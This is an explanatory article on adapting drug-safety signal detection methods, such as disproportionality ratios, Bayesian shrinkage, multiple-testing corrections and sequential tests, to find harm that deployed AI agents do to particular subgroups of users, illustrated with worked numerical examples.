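# Detecting harms to particular groups of users after AI agents are deployed, with methods from drug safety

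## What a safety signal is, and how averages hide harm to a small group

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects. Regulators search those reports, along with health records and published studies, for patterns nobody saw in the trials, and investigate the ones that look serious. They look for harms confined to one age group or sex as well as harms to everybody. Since about 2019, researchers in medical informatics have argued that algorithms need the same kind of monitoring.

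Most of that argument concerns software that hospitals use. An AI agent is a different kind of product, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, often on behalf of a user or a business. It might book a trip, decide a refund request or rewrite files on somebody's computer. It can do this well for most people and badly for those who write to it in Portuguese or rely on a screen reader. A subgroup is a set of people defined by one or more attributes, such as age, language, disability or type of use. It is mostly an open question whether drug-safety statistics can identify a subgroup that an agent is harming when the evidence consists of complaints, ratings, refunds, usage logs and public posts.

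### From suspicion to action

A signal is evidence suggesting a new, possibly causal link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which covers how companies and regulators in the EU handle signals, also counts a new aspect of a known harm as a signal. Its examples include a change in the harm's distribution by sex, age or country. A known side effect that turns out to mainly affect elderly people is therefore a signal.

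The first step is detection. When there are few reports, reviewers read them one by one. In large databases, they also look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product, or from one group, than expected from a comparison. The next step is validation, in which reviewers check whether the reports justify more work. They ask whether the leaflet already lists the harm, how many cases remain after removing duplicates, whether the timing fits, and whether something else explains the cases better. They also consider whether the harm occurs in a vulnerable population, such as children or pregnant women.

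Assessors then examine the rest of the evidence, including trials, laboratory findings, and health databases that show who takes the drug. They may refute the signal, or conclude that a risk is new or has changed and propose an action such as a new warning. Urgent cases can justify precautions before the assessment ends. The US Food and Drug Administration's quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, states that a drug's appearance there does not mean the agency has found a causal link. Some listed signals lead to no action, while others lead to a label change or the drug's withdrawal.

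In *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, Star, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) looked for harms to children in the World Health Organization's global database. They took reports about under-18s as of September 2014, split them into four age bands, and ranked every combination of drug, event and age band by a score that combined disproportionality with the quality and recency of the reports. The list had 55,108 combinations, with a median of three reports each. Reviewers assessed 472 of them in a week. For 291, the product information already described the harm for that age group, and for 152, the reports suggested a more likely explanation or contained too little information. Reviewers kept 27 for further assessment, which produced eight signals, three of which were later added to product labels.

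The most productive of the four filters that Star and colleagues tried selected combinations that did not stand out in the database as a whole and that labels did not mention. About one in ten of these became a potential signal, which is fair evidence that splitting the data by age reveals harms that the pooled data do not. The evidence that the method finds harms specific to children is weaker, because six of the eight signals could apply to adults too and none of the 27 candidates came from children under two. Star and colleagues say the method needs refining on both counts. The study design also could not show how many real harms the screen missed.

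### Why trials miss these harms

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) says that studies during a drug's development usually have no more than about 3,000 participants. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case, and a single case is not enough to show a pattern.

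Harm to a small group is even harder to detect. If the group makes up 1% of patients and the trial enrols it in proportion, 30 of the 3,000 participants belong to it. If the harm affects 0.5% of patients generally and 1.5% of this group, the expected number of cases among the 30 is 0.45, compared with 0.15 at the general rate. In nearly two out of three such trials, the group would have no cases at all. Trials often do not enrol in proportion, and they tend to leave out the very young, the old, people with several illnesses and people who take other drugs. Star and colleagues add that trials that include children often report toxicity poorly, especially when they mix children with adults.

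Pre-release tests of an agent share only part of this problem. A developer can run an agent through a million simulated tasks, so sample size is less of a constraint than it is for a drug company. But the tests will not help much in detecting harm to 75-year-olds with poor eyesight if hardly any of the tasks resemble what those users ask for.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The rate of harm is the number of harms divided by exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or tasks that could have led to the harm. Relative risk is the rate of harm in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group or in the whole population.

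Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 users in a month and harms 0.5% of them. An update then triples the rate of harm in a group of 10,000 of those users and changes nothing for anyone else.

| | Users | Harmed before | Harmed after | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group | 10,000 | 50 | 150 | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
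| All users | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 0.50% | 0.51% |

If all users start at the same rate *r*, and the rate is multiplied by *R* in a group that makes up a share *p* of users, the overall rate becomes *r* × [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)]. Here *p* is 0.01 and *R* is 3, so the overall rate rises by 2%.

A rise of that size is easy to mistake for noise in the count for all million users. If harms occur independently across users, a monthly count that averages 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 70, and chance would push it up by 100 or more about one month in thirteen. Among the 10,000 people in the group, the expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. The same 100 extra cases put the group's count 14 standard deviations above what is expected, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

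The average can even improve. Suppose the same update also cuts the rate of harm for everyone else by 5%. The total falls to about 4,850 harmed users, or 0.49%, and the release looks successful on a dashboard that tracks the overall rate.

The choice of comparison also matters, though mostly for large groups. The group's relative risk is 3 compared with everyone else, and 2.94 compared with all users, which includes the group itself. If the harmed group were half of all users, the overall rate would be 1.0% and the group's relative risk compared with all users would be only 1.5, although members would still be three times as likely as non-members to be harmed.

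This optimistically assumes that the operator counts every harm and knows who belongs to the group. If one in twenty harmed users complains, the operator should expect 2.5 complaints a month from the group before the update and 7.5 after. An analyst who screens thousands of possible groups will see jumps that large by chance.

There is little direct evidence of what averages hide in deployed AI, and what exists comes from medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinical AI after its development. In one of these studies, Kore and colleagues (2024) found that the data reaching a system could shift in clinically meaningful ways without a marked change in the system's aggregate performance. This shows that an average can hide a change in the inputs, but it doesn't show that a particular group of patients was harmed.

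### What carries over from drugs to agents

The idea of a signal and the sequence from detection to action transfer fairly easily from drugs to AI agents, since neither depends on chemistry. Testing for cause may even be easier with agents. To learn whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor can stop the treatment and see if the symptom fades, or give it again and see if the symptom returns. Balendran and colleagues suggest that AI engineers reproduce the error under controlled conditions, then remove or swap parts of the system to find the one responsible. An engineer could also replay an agent's failed task with only the user's language changed, whereas a doctor can't repeat a treatment with only one trait of the patient changed. However, agents often behave differently on identical inputs, so a single replay is weak evidence, and the websites or accounts the agent acted on may have changed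 since the failure.

Frequent version changes are a bigger difficulty. A pill sold this year generally contains the same substance as one sold five years ago, so reports on it accumulate. An agent's developer can replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect new tools at any time, and each change arguably makes a new product with no reports yet. The European Medicines Agency recommends that companies and regulators screen the EU's database of suspected reactions at least every six months, but an agent may go through several versions in that time. Pooling reports across versions provides more data but makes it harder to detect a fault that only one version has, while analysing each version separately leaves only a handful of cases in each subgroup.

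Agents also have no fixed dose. A drug report can state how many milligrams a patient took, and if larger doses bring more reactions, assessors count that as evidence that the drug caused them. An analyst could measure exposure to an agent in users, conversations or tasks, and the choice can change the result. If every task carries a 0.1% risk of harm, whoever asks for it, someone who runs 200 tasks a month has an 18% chance of at least one harm that month, and someone who runs two has a 0.2% chance. The heavy user's risk is about 90 times as high per person but the same per task. If blind users rely on the agent more than other users do, an analyst could report a large disparity or none from the same data.

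An agent can also harm people who never used it, such as an applicant it screened out or a shopkeeper whose inbox it flooded. They may not know that an agent was involved, and the user log has no record of them. Drug safety has a small version of this problem with babies harmed in the womb. Star and colleagues excluded reports of such harm from their screen of children's data because the reports often give the mother's age or no age.

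Agents also have no shared set of harm codes, standard labels that everyone who records a harm would apply in the same way. This may be the most damaging gap for statistics. The FDA codes drug reports using terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so an analyst can count similar reactions together even when patients describe them in different words. Without such codes for agents, one company may file a wrongly cancelled flight under "booking error" and another under "unauthorised action", which makes their counts hardly comparable.

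Usage, the denominator in a complaint rate, is easier to measure for AI agents than for drugs. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The agency's disclaimer, as relayed by the law firm Reed Smith, says the system alone cannot show the true incidence of a reaction, because many cases go unreported and nobody records how often people use the drug. *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, quotes another line that rules out comparing event rates between products. An agent's operator can usually log every task, with its time, version and language, and divide complaints by use. But the log may not record users' age or disability, so the operator may know the total number of tasks exactly and still have to guess how many came from a particular group.

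### Proposals to borrow, and the state of monitoring

The borrowed approach is called algorithmovigilance. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, made the case for it in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. Many writers credit him with the term, which was in use by December 2019, when he and three colleagues held a panel on the subject (Regenstrief Institute, *Algorithmovigilance*, 2019). Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. In 2021, the Regenstrief Institute quoted his reason for continuing this work after launch: performance changes with new data, new settings and new ways of interacting with people, so a useful tool can become harmful.

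Balendran and colleagues propose a set of practices modelled on drug safety. They want evaluation to continue after approval, and anyone in contact with a system to be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", including the software version and the sequence of events. Hospitals would describe systems and data in shared terms and investigate causes. A document like a drug leaflet would list known harms, how often they occur, and how the system performs for particular subgroups, or state that nobody has checked. The proposals concern health care, though Balendran and colleagues suggest that the ideas apply elsewhere, and they report no trial of these practices.

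Evidence on algorithmovigilance has been slow to appear, and El Arab and colleagues called its empirical base "thin". They searched four databases up to the end of February 2026, screened 628 records and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Radiology dominated, and few of the studies monitored a system in live use. The reviewers classed the studies of language models as pre-deployment safety tests, so this literature offers almost nothing on monitoring deployed agents.

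For AI outside medicine, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed monitoring after release in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues report wide agreement that such monitoring is necessary, but describe best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology as "nascent". They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for which they list 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 attendees at a larger consortium meeting. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by type of monitoring and obstacle, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

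This is a record of what practitioners said was missing. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or how well any method works. The literature search stopped at June 2025, so newer methods are not included. The record is still useful as a list of obstacles, several of which directly concern subgroups. Attendees said that operators often do not know whether their users are children, elderly people or doctors, and that practitioners make too little use of the data they already collect on usage. Each incident database applies its own criteria, which is another example of the vocabulary problem. Vendors release new features faster than organisations can arrange to monitor them. One attendee asked "how do we see certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event", and Rao and colleagues list the question among the gaps but don't propose a way to answer it.

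## How drug safety counts reports against expectation

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, accounts of suspected harm that someone chose to submit. These reports cannot give a true rate of harm, so analysts look for disproportionality, meaning that a harm is reported with a drug more often than expected (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*). The same arithmetic works on complaints about AI agents, although the published evaluations of it concern drugs.

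### The two-by-two table

Suppose a consumer agency holds 11,000 complaints about AI agents that manage people's accounts, and 1,000 of them concern one agent.

| | Wrongful account closure | Any other harm | All complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This agent | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other agents | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All agents | 130 | 10,870 | 11,000 |

Closures make up 3% of the complaints about this agent and 1% of those about the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second, which gives 3.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which gives (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900), or about 3.06. The two ratios are close because closures are a small share of the complaints in both rows.

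A third approach starts from an expected count. If closures made up the same share of every agent's complaints, this agent would have 1,000 × 130 ÷ 11,000, or about 11.8. It has 30, which is 2.5 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the 130 closures behind the expected count include the agent's own 30. The information component (IC) adds one half to the observed and expected counts and takes the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

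IC = log₂[(30 + ½) ÷ (11.8 + ½)] ≈ 1.31

An IC of zero means that the count matches expectation, and each additional unit means a doubling.

Including the product's own reports in the expected count makes little difference in a database that covers thousands of drugs, but it could matter a lot for agents. Unlike the PRR and ROR, the observed-to-expected ratio has a maximum, which is the total number of complaints divided by the number about the agent (11 in this example). If half of all complaints were about one agent, its ratio could not go above 2, even if that agent were responsible for every closure in the file.

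All three measures assume that the other reports reflect how often the event turns up anyway. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that this works for drugs because the other reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which do not cause the event. The assumption is less safe for agents. If most agents in the file run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model raises the closure share in both rows and the ratio stays near 1.

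### Shrinkage

Splitting reports by group leaves very small counts. In Star and colleagues' screen of reports about children, 83% of the entries for newborns rested on one or two reports. One complaint where the analyst expected 0.1 gives the same ratio, 10, as 30 complaints where the analyst expected 3, but the single complaint is much weaker evidence.

The IC deals with this by adding a half to both the observed and expected counts. The first ratio becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 and the second becomes 30.5 ÷ 3.5 = 8.7. With only one complaint, the adjusted ratio cannot exceed 3, however small the expected count. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards 1, the value for no association. The effect is strongest when there is little data.

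The halves come from a Bayesian model. Let *E* be the expected count and λ the true ratio of observed to expected reports, so that the observed count *O* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*. Before seeing any data, the analyst assumes λ follows a gamma distribution with shape ½ and rate ½, whose mean is 1. After *O* reports, λ follows a gamma distribution with shape *O* + ½ and rate *E* + ½, whose mean is the shrunk ratio. The middle 95% of that distribution gives a credibility interval. The lower end of the interval for the IC is about 0.7 in the closure example, which is above zero, and about −2.5 for the lone complaint.

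William DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson method, published in 1999, extends the same idea by estimating the starting distribution from the whole database instead of fixing it in advance. It assumes that the true ratios across all pairs of product and harm follow a mixture of two gamma distributions. Typically, one describes the many unremarkable pairs and the other describes the few with high ratios. The analyst fits a shape and a rate for each distribution, plus the mixing proportion, to all the counts at once. For each pair, the analyst then uses *O* and *E* to update both distributions as before, and shifts the weight towards whichever predicted the count better. The usual summaries are the geometric mean of the updated distribution and its 5th percentile, called EB05.

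The fitted distribution affects how much each ratio shrinks. With a single gamma distribution whose shape and rate both equal 2, which describes a database where most true ratios lie closer to 1, the lone complaint's ratio would shrink from 10 to 1.4, while the ratio for the 30 closures would fall only from 2.5 to 2.3.

Bangard and colleagues base their score on the probability that a random draw of the same number of reports would contain at least as many cases. A lower probability gives a higher score, so 50 cases in 100 reports score higher than 5 in 10, even though the proportion is the same.

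### Thresholds, and how many known harms they catch

*Drug-induced male infertility*, a 2026 study of two drug databases, uses a typical set of thresholds, each requiring at least three reports.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Account closures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 | 3.0, chi-square about 31 |
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1 | 3.06, lower end about 2.0 |
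| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | 1.31, lower end about 0.7 |
| Gamma-Poisson | EB05 above 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

Chi-square measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the drug and the event were independent. It exceeds 4 by chance about one time in twenty. A pair that passes is a statistical flag but does not yet count as a signal.

The choice among these measures matters little. Much of the evidence comes from PROTECT, a research consortium that the European Medicines Agency coordinated from 2009 to 2015 (Kurz, 2017, *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*). Its researchers tested 15 sets of rules, built on five measures, on reports about 220 products in seven databases, and found that no measure beat the rest. In an agency presentation, *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, Candore (2016) says that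 the ROR can approximate all the other measures if given suitable thresholds, and that thresholds affect performance more than the formula does.

Candore gives performance figures for EudraVigilance, the EU's database, treating the side effects already listed in product information as the known ones. The standard screen, which requires at least three reports and a lower ROR bound above 1, flagged 40.6% of known side effects (its sensitivity), and 11.0% of its flags matched a known side effect (its precision). Requiring five reports lowered sensitivity to 35.6% and raised precision to 15.3%.

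Measured precision may be too low, because a flag that matches nothing on the label could still be a real side effect that nobody has confirmed. Doctors may also report a side effect more readily because the label mentions it, which would make sensitivity look higher than it would be for an unknown harm. The European Medicines Agency advises using such figures mainly to compare methods within one database at one point in time.

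Besides using ratios, the agency flags any report of certain serious events that drugs are known to cause. These flags were as precise (15.4%) as the five-report rule. An agent's operator could similarly review every complaint of, say, an unauthorised payment.

Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, report much better results from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. They used a reference set of 165 true and 234 false pairs of drugs and harms, covering kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding. The basic ROR analysis missed 59 of the true pairs and flagged 17 of the false ones, giving a sensitivity of about 64% and a precision of about 86%. But about two in five pairs in this set were true, and the proportion is far lower in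 a live database, so the 86% is a poor guide to the precision a reviewer would see in practice.

Khouri and colleagues' more useful finding is that results often changed when they repeated the analysis in seven versions, for example with only US reports or only reports from health professionals. Just 37 of the 165 true pairs raised a flag in all seven versions, and 125 of the 234 false pairs raised none. They say that almost 60% of pairs gave both positive and negative results, but that figure seems to count every pair outside those two groups, so it may include some that all seven versions got wrong. Even so, true pairs raised a median of five flags and false pairs a median of zero, which is a decent argument for running several versions and counting how many agree.

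### Adjusting for a group or analysing it separately

Suppose 1,200 of the 11,000 complaints come from people who use agents in Portuguese.

| | Closures, this agent | Closures, other agents | PRR | Observed ÷ expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese | 20 of 200 | 10 of 1,000 | 10.0 | 20 ÷ 5.0 = 4.0 |
| Other languages | 10 of 800 | 90 of 9,000 | 1.25 | 10 ÷ 8.2 = 1.2 |
| Everyone | 30 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 3.0 | 30 ÷ 11.8 = 2.5 |

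Stratification calculates the expected count within each language group and then combines the groups, which gives 30 observed reports against 13.2 expected, a ratio of 2.3. This corrects for differences in user mix. If Portuguese speakers often complained about closures with every agent, and this agent just had more Portuguese-speaking users, the stratified ratio would be about 1. But stratification gives one ratio for all users, and 2.3 is not accurate for either group. Subgrouping calculates a ratio for each group and shows that the problem is almost entirely among Portuguese speakers.

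PROTECT's researchers compared subgrouping and stratification with unadjusted analysis in two company databases, one national database and two international ones. Subgrouping beat stratification in all five. In the large international databases, it also beat unadjusted analysis on both sensitivity and precision, while in the smaller databases it tended to improve precision but lose some sensitivity. Age and region or country were the most promising ways to split the data. The gains were modest. In Candore's plot, every variant has a sensitivity between 35% and 42% and a precision between 10% and 14%.

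*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios*, which analyzed US reports from 2015 to 2017, also found that splitting by age or sex improved sensitivity and precision. Splitting by age raised the number of signals by 34.5%. However, the best c-statistic, which measures how well a method separates true pairs from false ones, was 0.468, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Comparing two groups of users directly, without using reports on other products, can mislead. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Adverse events associated with tirzepatide*, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. Among US reports on the drug, the odds that a report mentioned itching at the injection site were 2.4 times as high for women as for men. But when they compared each sex's tirzepatide reports with the same sex's reports on other drugs, the ratio was about 12.5 for both, so the difference between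 the sexes was probably not specific to tirzepatide. To account for such differences, the European Medicines Agency divides the ROR for children or older people by the ROR for everyone else. In the closure example, this "relative ROR" is about 8.8 for Portuguese speakers.

### Searching for risk groups in VigiBase

*Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection* (Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues, 2020) screened 15.4 million reports for risk groups defined by age, sex, body mass index, pregnancy, underlying condition, country or region. Each combination of drug, event and group had to pass two tests: the event had to stand out in the group but not in the database as a whole, and the group's observed-to-expected ratio had to be at least twice the ratio in the rest of the database. To limit chance findings among so many comparisons, the study generally required a 99.9% credibility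 interval above zero in the group, instead of the usual 95%.

Reviewers assessed the 354 highest-ranked combinations, examined 19 in depth and published seven as signals. One was hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone in people aged 75 and over, and another was blood clots with aflibercept in men. Six of the seven concerned already known side effects, so only the group was new. An agent's operator would want this kind of finding. But publication here means that assessors found the case plausible, and the study reports no later confirmation.

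Some of the rejected combinations had other possible explanations. Leuprorelin treats prostate cancer in men and endometriosis in women, so a difference between the sexes could come from the disease. Doctors in one country probably filed more reports on a drug because they were monitoring it closely. None of the 92 assessed combinations involving pregnancy or an underlying condition merited in-depth review. Reports seldom record pregnancy clearly, so Sandberg and colleagues had to infer it from other details. An operator who guesses a user's disability from behaviour would have the same problem.

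Their first test also has a serious drawback. In the closure example, Portuguese speakers easily meet the second test and the 99.9% requirement, but the harm to them is large enough to make the agent stand out in the complaints as a whole, so the rules would discard the case. Something like this happened with aseptic meningitis. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* started from a screen in which amoxicillin-clavulanic acid stood out among men but not overall. Amoxicillin alone stood out both among men and overall, and it entered the study only because reviewers widened their search.

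Mahaux, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk*, tested the effect of this by searching US reports for 27 group-specific risks that the EU's drug safety committee had discussed. They found two using Sandberg and colleagues' rules, and 14 after dropping the requirement that the harm be absent from the overall data. These counts are generous, because a risk counted as found if any one of its many matching pairs of drug and event was flagged. The set also contained no false examples, so the number of extra false alarms the looser rule would bring is unknown. Still, for agents it looks wise to drop that requirement and keep the comparison between the group and everyone else.

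The paediatric screen by Star and colleagues had a different weakness. It flagged harms that appeared more often than expected in children's reports, but did not test whether children differed from adults. This helps explain why most of its eight signals could also apply to adults. The two exceptions, off-label use of dextromethorphan and accidental overdoses of olanzapine in young children, concerned how children came to take the drug. Complaints about agents could contain similar cases, such as a child spending a parent's money through a shopping agent.

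### Masking and the choice of comparison

Every complaint adds to some agent's total, so one heavily reported harm can hide another, an effect called masking. Suppose a rival agent has a well-publicised failure that adds 400 closure complaints to the file. The other agents now have 500 closures in 10,400 complaints, or 4.8%, and the first agent's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.6, though nothing about that agent has changed. Alternatively, suppose the first agent has an outage that brings 1,000 complaints about lost work. Closures are now 30 of its 2,000 complaints, and its PRR falls from 3.0 to 1.5.

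One remedy for masking is to remove the dominant product or harm and recalculate. The European Medicines Agency leaves reports that stem from lawsuits out of its ROR calculation, though reviewers still read them. Another remedy is to split the data into smaller groups. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* grouped similar reports and raised the share of known side effects found from 29.9% to 40.4%, but precision fell from 54.6% to 48.8%. Splitting can also make masking worse, because many complaints about one harm make up a larger share of a small group than of the whole file.

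Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, tested narrower comparisons on two prostate drugs and two diabetes drugs. Comparing each drug only with others for the same disease area removed up to 63% of the false flags that came from the disease itself, and revealed a few masked side effects. But when they compared only drugs of the same class, none of metformin's known side effects were flagged. Four drugs are a small test, but the mechanism is clear enough. Drugs of the same class share side effects, so those effects don't stand out when the drugs are compared with each other. For an agent that manages accounts, other account-managing agents are probably a better comparison than coding agents, as long as they don't all share one model.

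The comparison group could also be the agent's own past complaints. If the second row of the first table held last year's complaints, a PRR of 3.0 would point to something that changed this year. Adding the new complaints to the old ones would hide the change, because closures would make up 130 of 11,000 complaints, or 1.2%, compared with 1% last year. The European Medicines Agency warns that cumulative statistics are slow to reflect change in this way, and notes that researchers have done little to test methods that track changes over time.

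### "Only a hypothesis"

Anyone can download the FDA's reports and calculate these ratios, and many published papers contain little else. Specialists in drug safety have criticised these papers for poor reporting and overconfident conclusions, and some have written guidelines for them. The ratios don't account for how many people took each drug, they reflect any bias in who reports, and they usually ignore other differences between patients. Khouri and colleagues add that, without a protocol registered in advance, an author can run several versions of the analysis and publish the one that produces a safety signal.

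Some researchers guard against false alarms by requiring several measures to agree. *Safety profile and potential clinical risks of xanomeline and trospium chloride* counts an event as a signal only if all four measures pass their thresholds. This protects less than four independent checks would, because all four measures are calculated from the same table and are affected by the same biases. In effect, the rule applies the strictest of the four thresholds.

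Disproportionality analysis is usually defended on the grounds that it only generates hypotheses. That is a fair defence of a regulator's screen, where a flag leads reviewers to read the reports, but it is less convincing for a paper that stops at the ratio and then recommends action. Yu and colleagues found that professionals and consumers tended to report different problems with tirzepatide, and inferred an "urgent necessity" of educating consumers about some of them. They also found that nausea made up a larger share of the reports at the lowest of the three doses they compared. They note that patients start on this dose and suggest that the nausea fades with continued use. Patients who felt sick may also have stopped before reaching a higher dose. Reports about an AI agent could show the same pattern if new users who had a bad first week stopped using it.

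### When to use a harm rate instead

Suppose usage logs show that the agent in the first table carried out 60,000 account reviews and wrongly closed 60 accounts, while the other agents carried out 200,000 and wrongly closed 200. The rate of wrongful closures is 0.1% for both. The PRR is then 3.0 because account reviews make up a larger share of this agent's use than of the other agents' use.

Ratios of reports can also miss a harm completely. If every kind of failure is three times as common for Portuguese speakers as for other users, each harm makes up the same share of their complaints as of everyone else's, and every ratio stays at 1. Only a rate can reveal this across-the-board harm, which seems quite likely for a group whose language or assistive software the agent handles badly.

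Operators should therefore use a rate instead of the ratio when they can count the tasks or users in each group and the harm leaves a trace in the logs even if nobody complains. Duplicate payments and reinstated accounts might qualify, but bad advice mostly wouldn't.

Complaints divided by usage are a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because they also depend on people's willingness to complain. The ratio is not affected by a general reluctance to complain. If Portuguese speakers are half as likely as others to complain about anything, their complaint rate falls by half, but each harm's share of their complaints stays the same. If they are especially reluctant to complain about closures, both measures are biased.

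## Controlling false alarms across many groups and repeated looks

Suppose an operator tests 200 subgroups for 25 harms each, or 5,000 tests in all. In ten of these tests the harm is real, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm (80% power). At the usual 5% significance threshold, the operator should expect 8 true alarms and about 250 false ones, which are 5% of the 4,990 tests where there is no real harm. A reviewer would have to investigate about 32 alarms, on average, to find each real harm.

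Checking the data every week adds to the false alarms that come from testing many groups, because random variation can trigger a new one at each check. The remedies come mostly from vaccine monitoring and statistical theory, and there is little sign that anyone has tried them on groups of people who use AI agents. The nearest case is *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential tests to the steps of individual agent runs.

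### Corrections and what they cost

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the group suffers no excess harm. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, so with 5,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00001. This guarantees that the chance of any false alarm across all the tests is at most 5%, however much the groups overlap, but the stricter threshold also makes real harms easier to miss.

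| Threshold for each test | Real effects found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 8 | 250 | 3% |
| 0.0005 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 0.00001 (Bonferroni) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 88% |

These figures assume normally distributed test statistics and ten equally strong effects. With Bonferroni, the operator would usually find none of the ten. Restoring 80% power would take about 4.2 times as much data on each group, which a small group may need months to produce. The middle row roughly matches the standard that Sandberg and colleagues set with their 99.9% interval. It seems like a reasonable compromise if someone will read every flagged case.

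Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of raised signals that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with a limit of *k* × *q* ÷ *m*, where *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. The analyst then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and raises a signal for that test and every test before it. With 5,000 tests and *q* at 10%, the first limit is 0.00002, the tenth is 0.0002 and the hundredth is 0.002.

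The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure helps little when real effects are as rare as in the example, because a single small p-value must still be below 0.00002 to be flagged. But if 500 of the 5,000 effects were real, Bonferroni would find about 19 of them and Benjamini-Hochberg about 230, along with about 23 false alarms. The procedure is therefore more useful after an update that breaks an agent for many groups at once than in a search for one overlooked group. It also limits the share of false alarms only on average over many batches of tests, and the usual proof requires the tests to be independent or positively related. Tests of groups' shares of the same pool of complaints can violate that requirement, because a rise in one group's share lowers others.

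The guarantee covers only the tests that the analyst ranks together. In *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure separately on all the reports and on each subgroup, such as adolescents or pregnant women. They warn that this does not control errors across the subgroups combined, and call the subgroup findings exploratory. In a group with no real effects, any discovery is false, and the procedure at a 5% setting has up to a 5% chance of producing at least one. An operator who ran it separately on 200 such groups might get false discoveries in about ten of them.

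Another approach is to use data from related groups when estimating each group's risk. The corrections above treat Portuguese speakers aged 75 and over separately from those aged 65 to 74, although the same fault could easily affect both. A hierarchical model applies the same kind of shrinkage as the information component, but towards the average of related groups instead of towards 1. Suppose the oldest Portuguese speakers have an estimated relative risk of 4.0, with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average across all Portuguese speakers is 1.5, and the true values for the age bands vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale. The weight on the group's own data is then 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.26, and the estimate falls from 4.0 to about 1.9. With ten times as much data, it would fall only to about 3.2.

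If the model describes the differences between groups well, shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, and tiny groups seldom top the list by chance. Shrinkage does not cap the number of false alarms unless the analyst adds a rule that does. It also tends to underestimate the risk in groups with unusually high risk, which are the groups surveillance is meant to find. For example, if the oldest Portuguese speakers have a true relative risk of 4, their estimate will stay near 2 until they have suffered more harm.

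### Repeated looks and vaccine monitoring

An analyst who runs a two-sided 5% test once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the data arrive in ten equal batches and the analyst reruns the test on all the data so far after each batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The chance keeps growing with the number of looks, and an analyst who never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm.

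Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows continuous checking by comparing two hypotheses, no extra risk and one specific level of extra risk. The level chosen can change the result. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, Davis (2013) recalls that US researchers got opposite answers when they tested a new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses whichever relative risk above 1 best fits the data so far.

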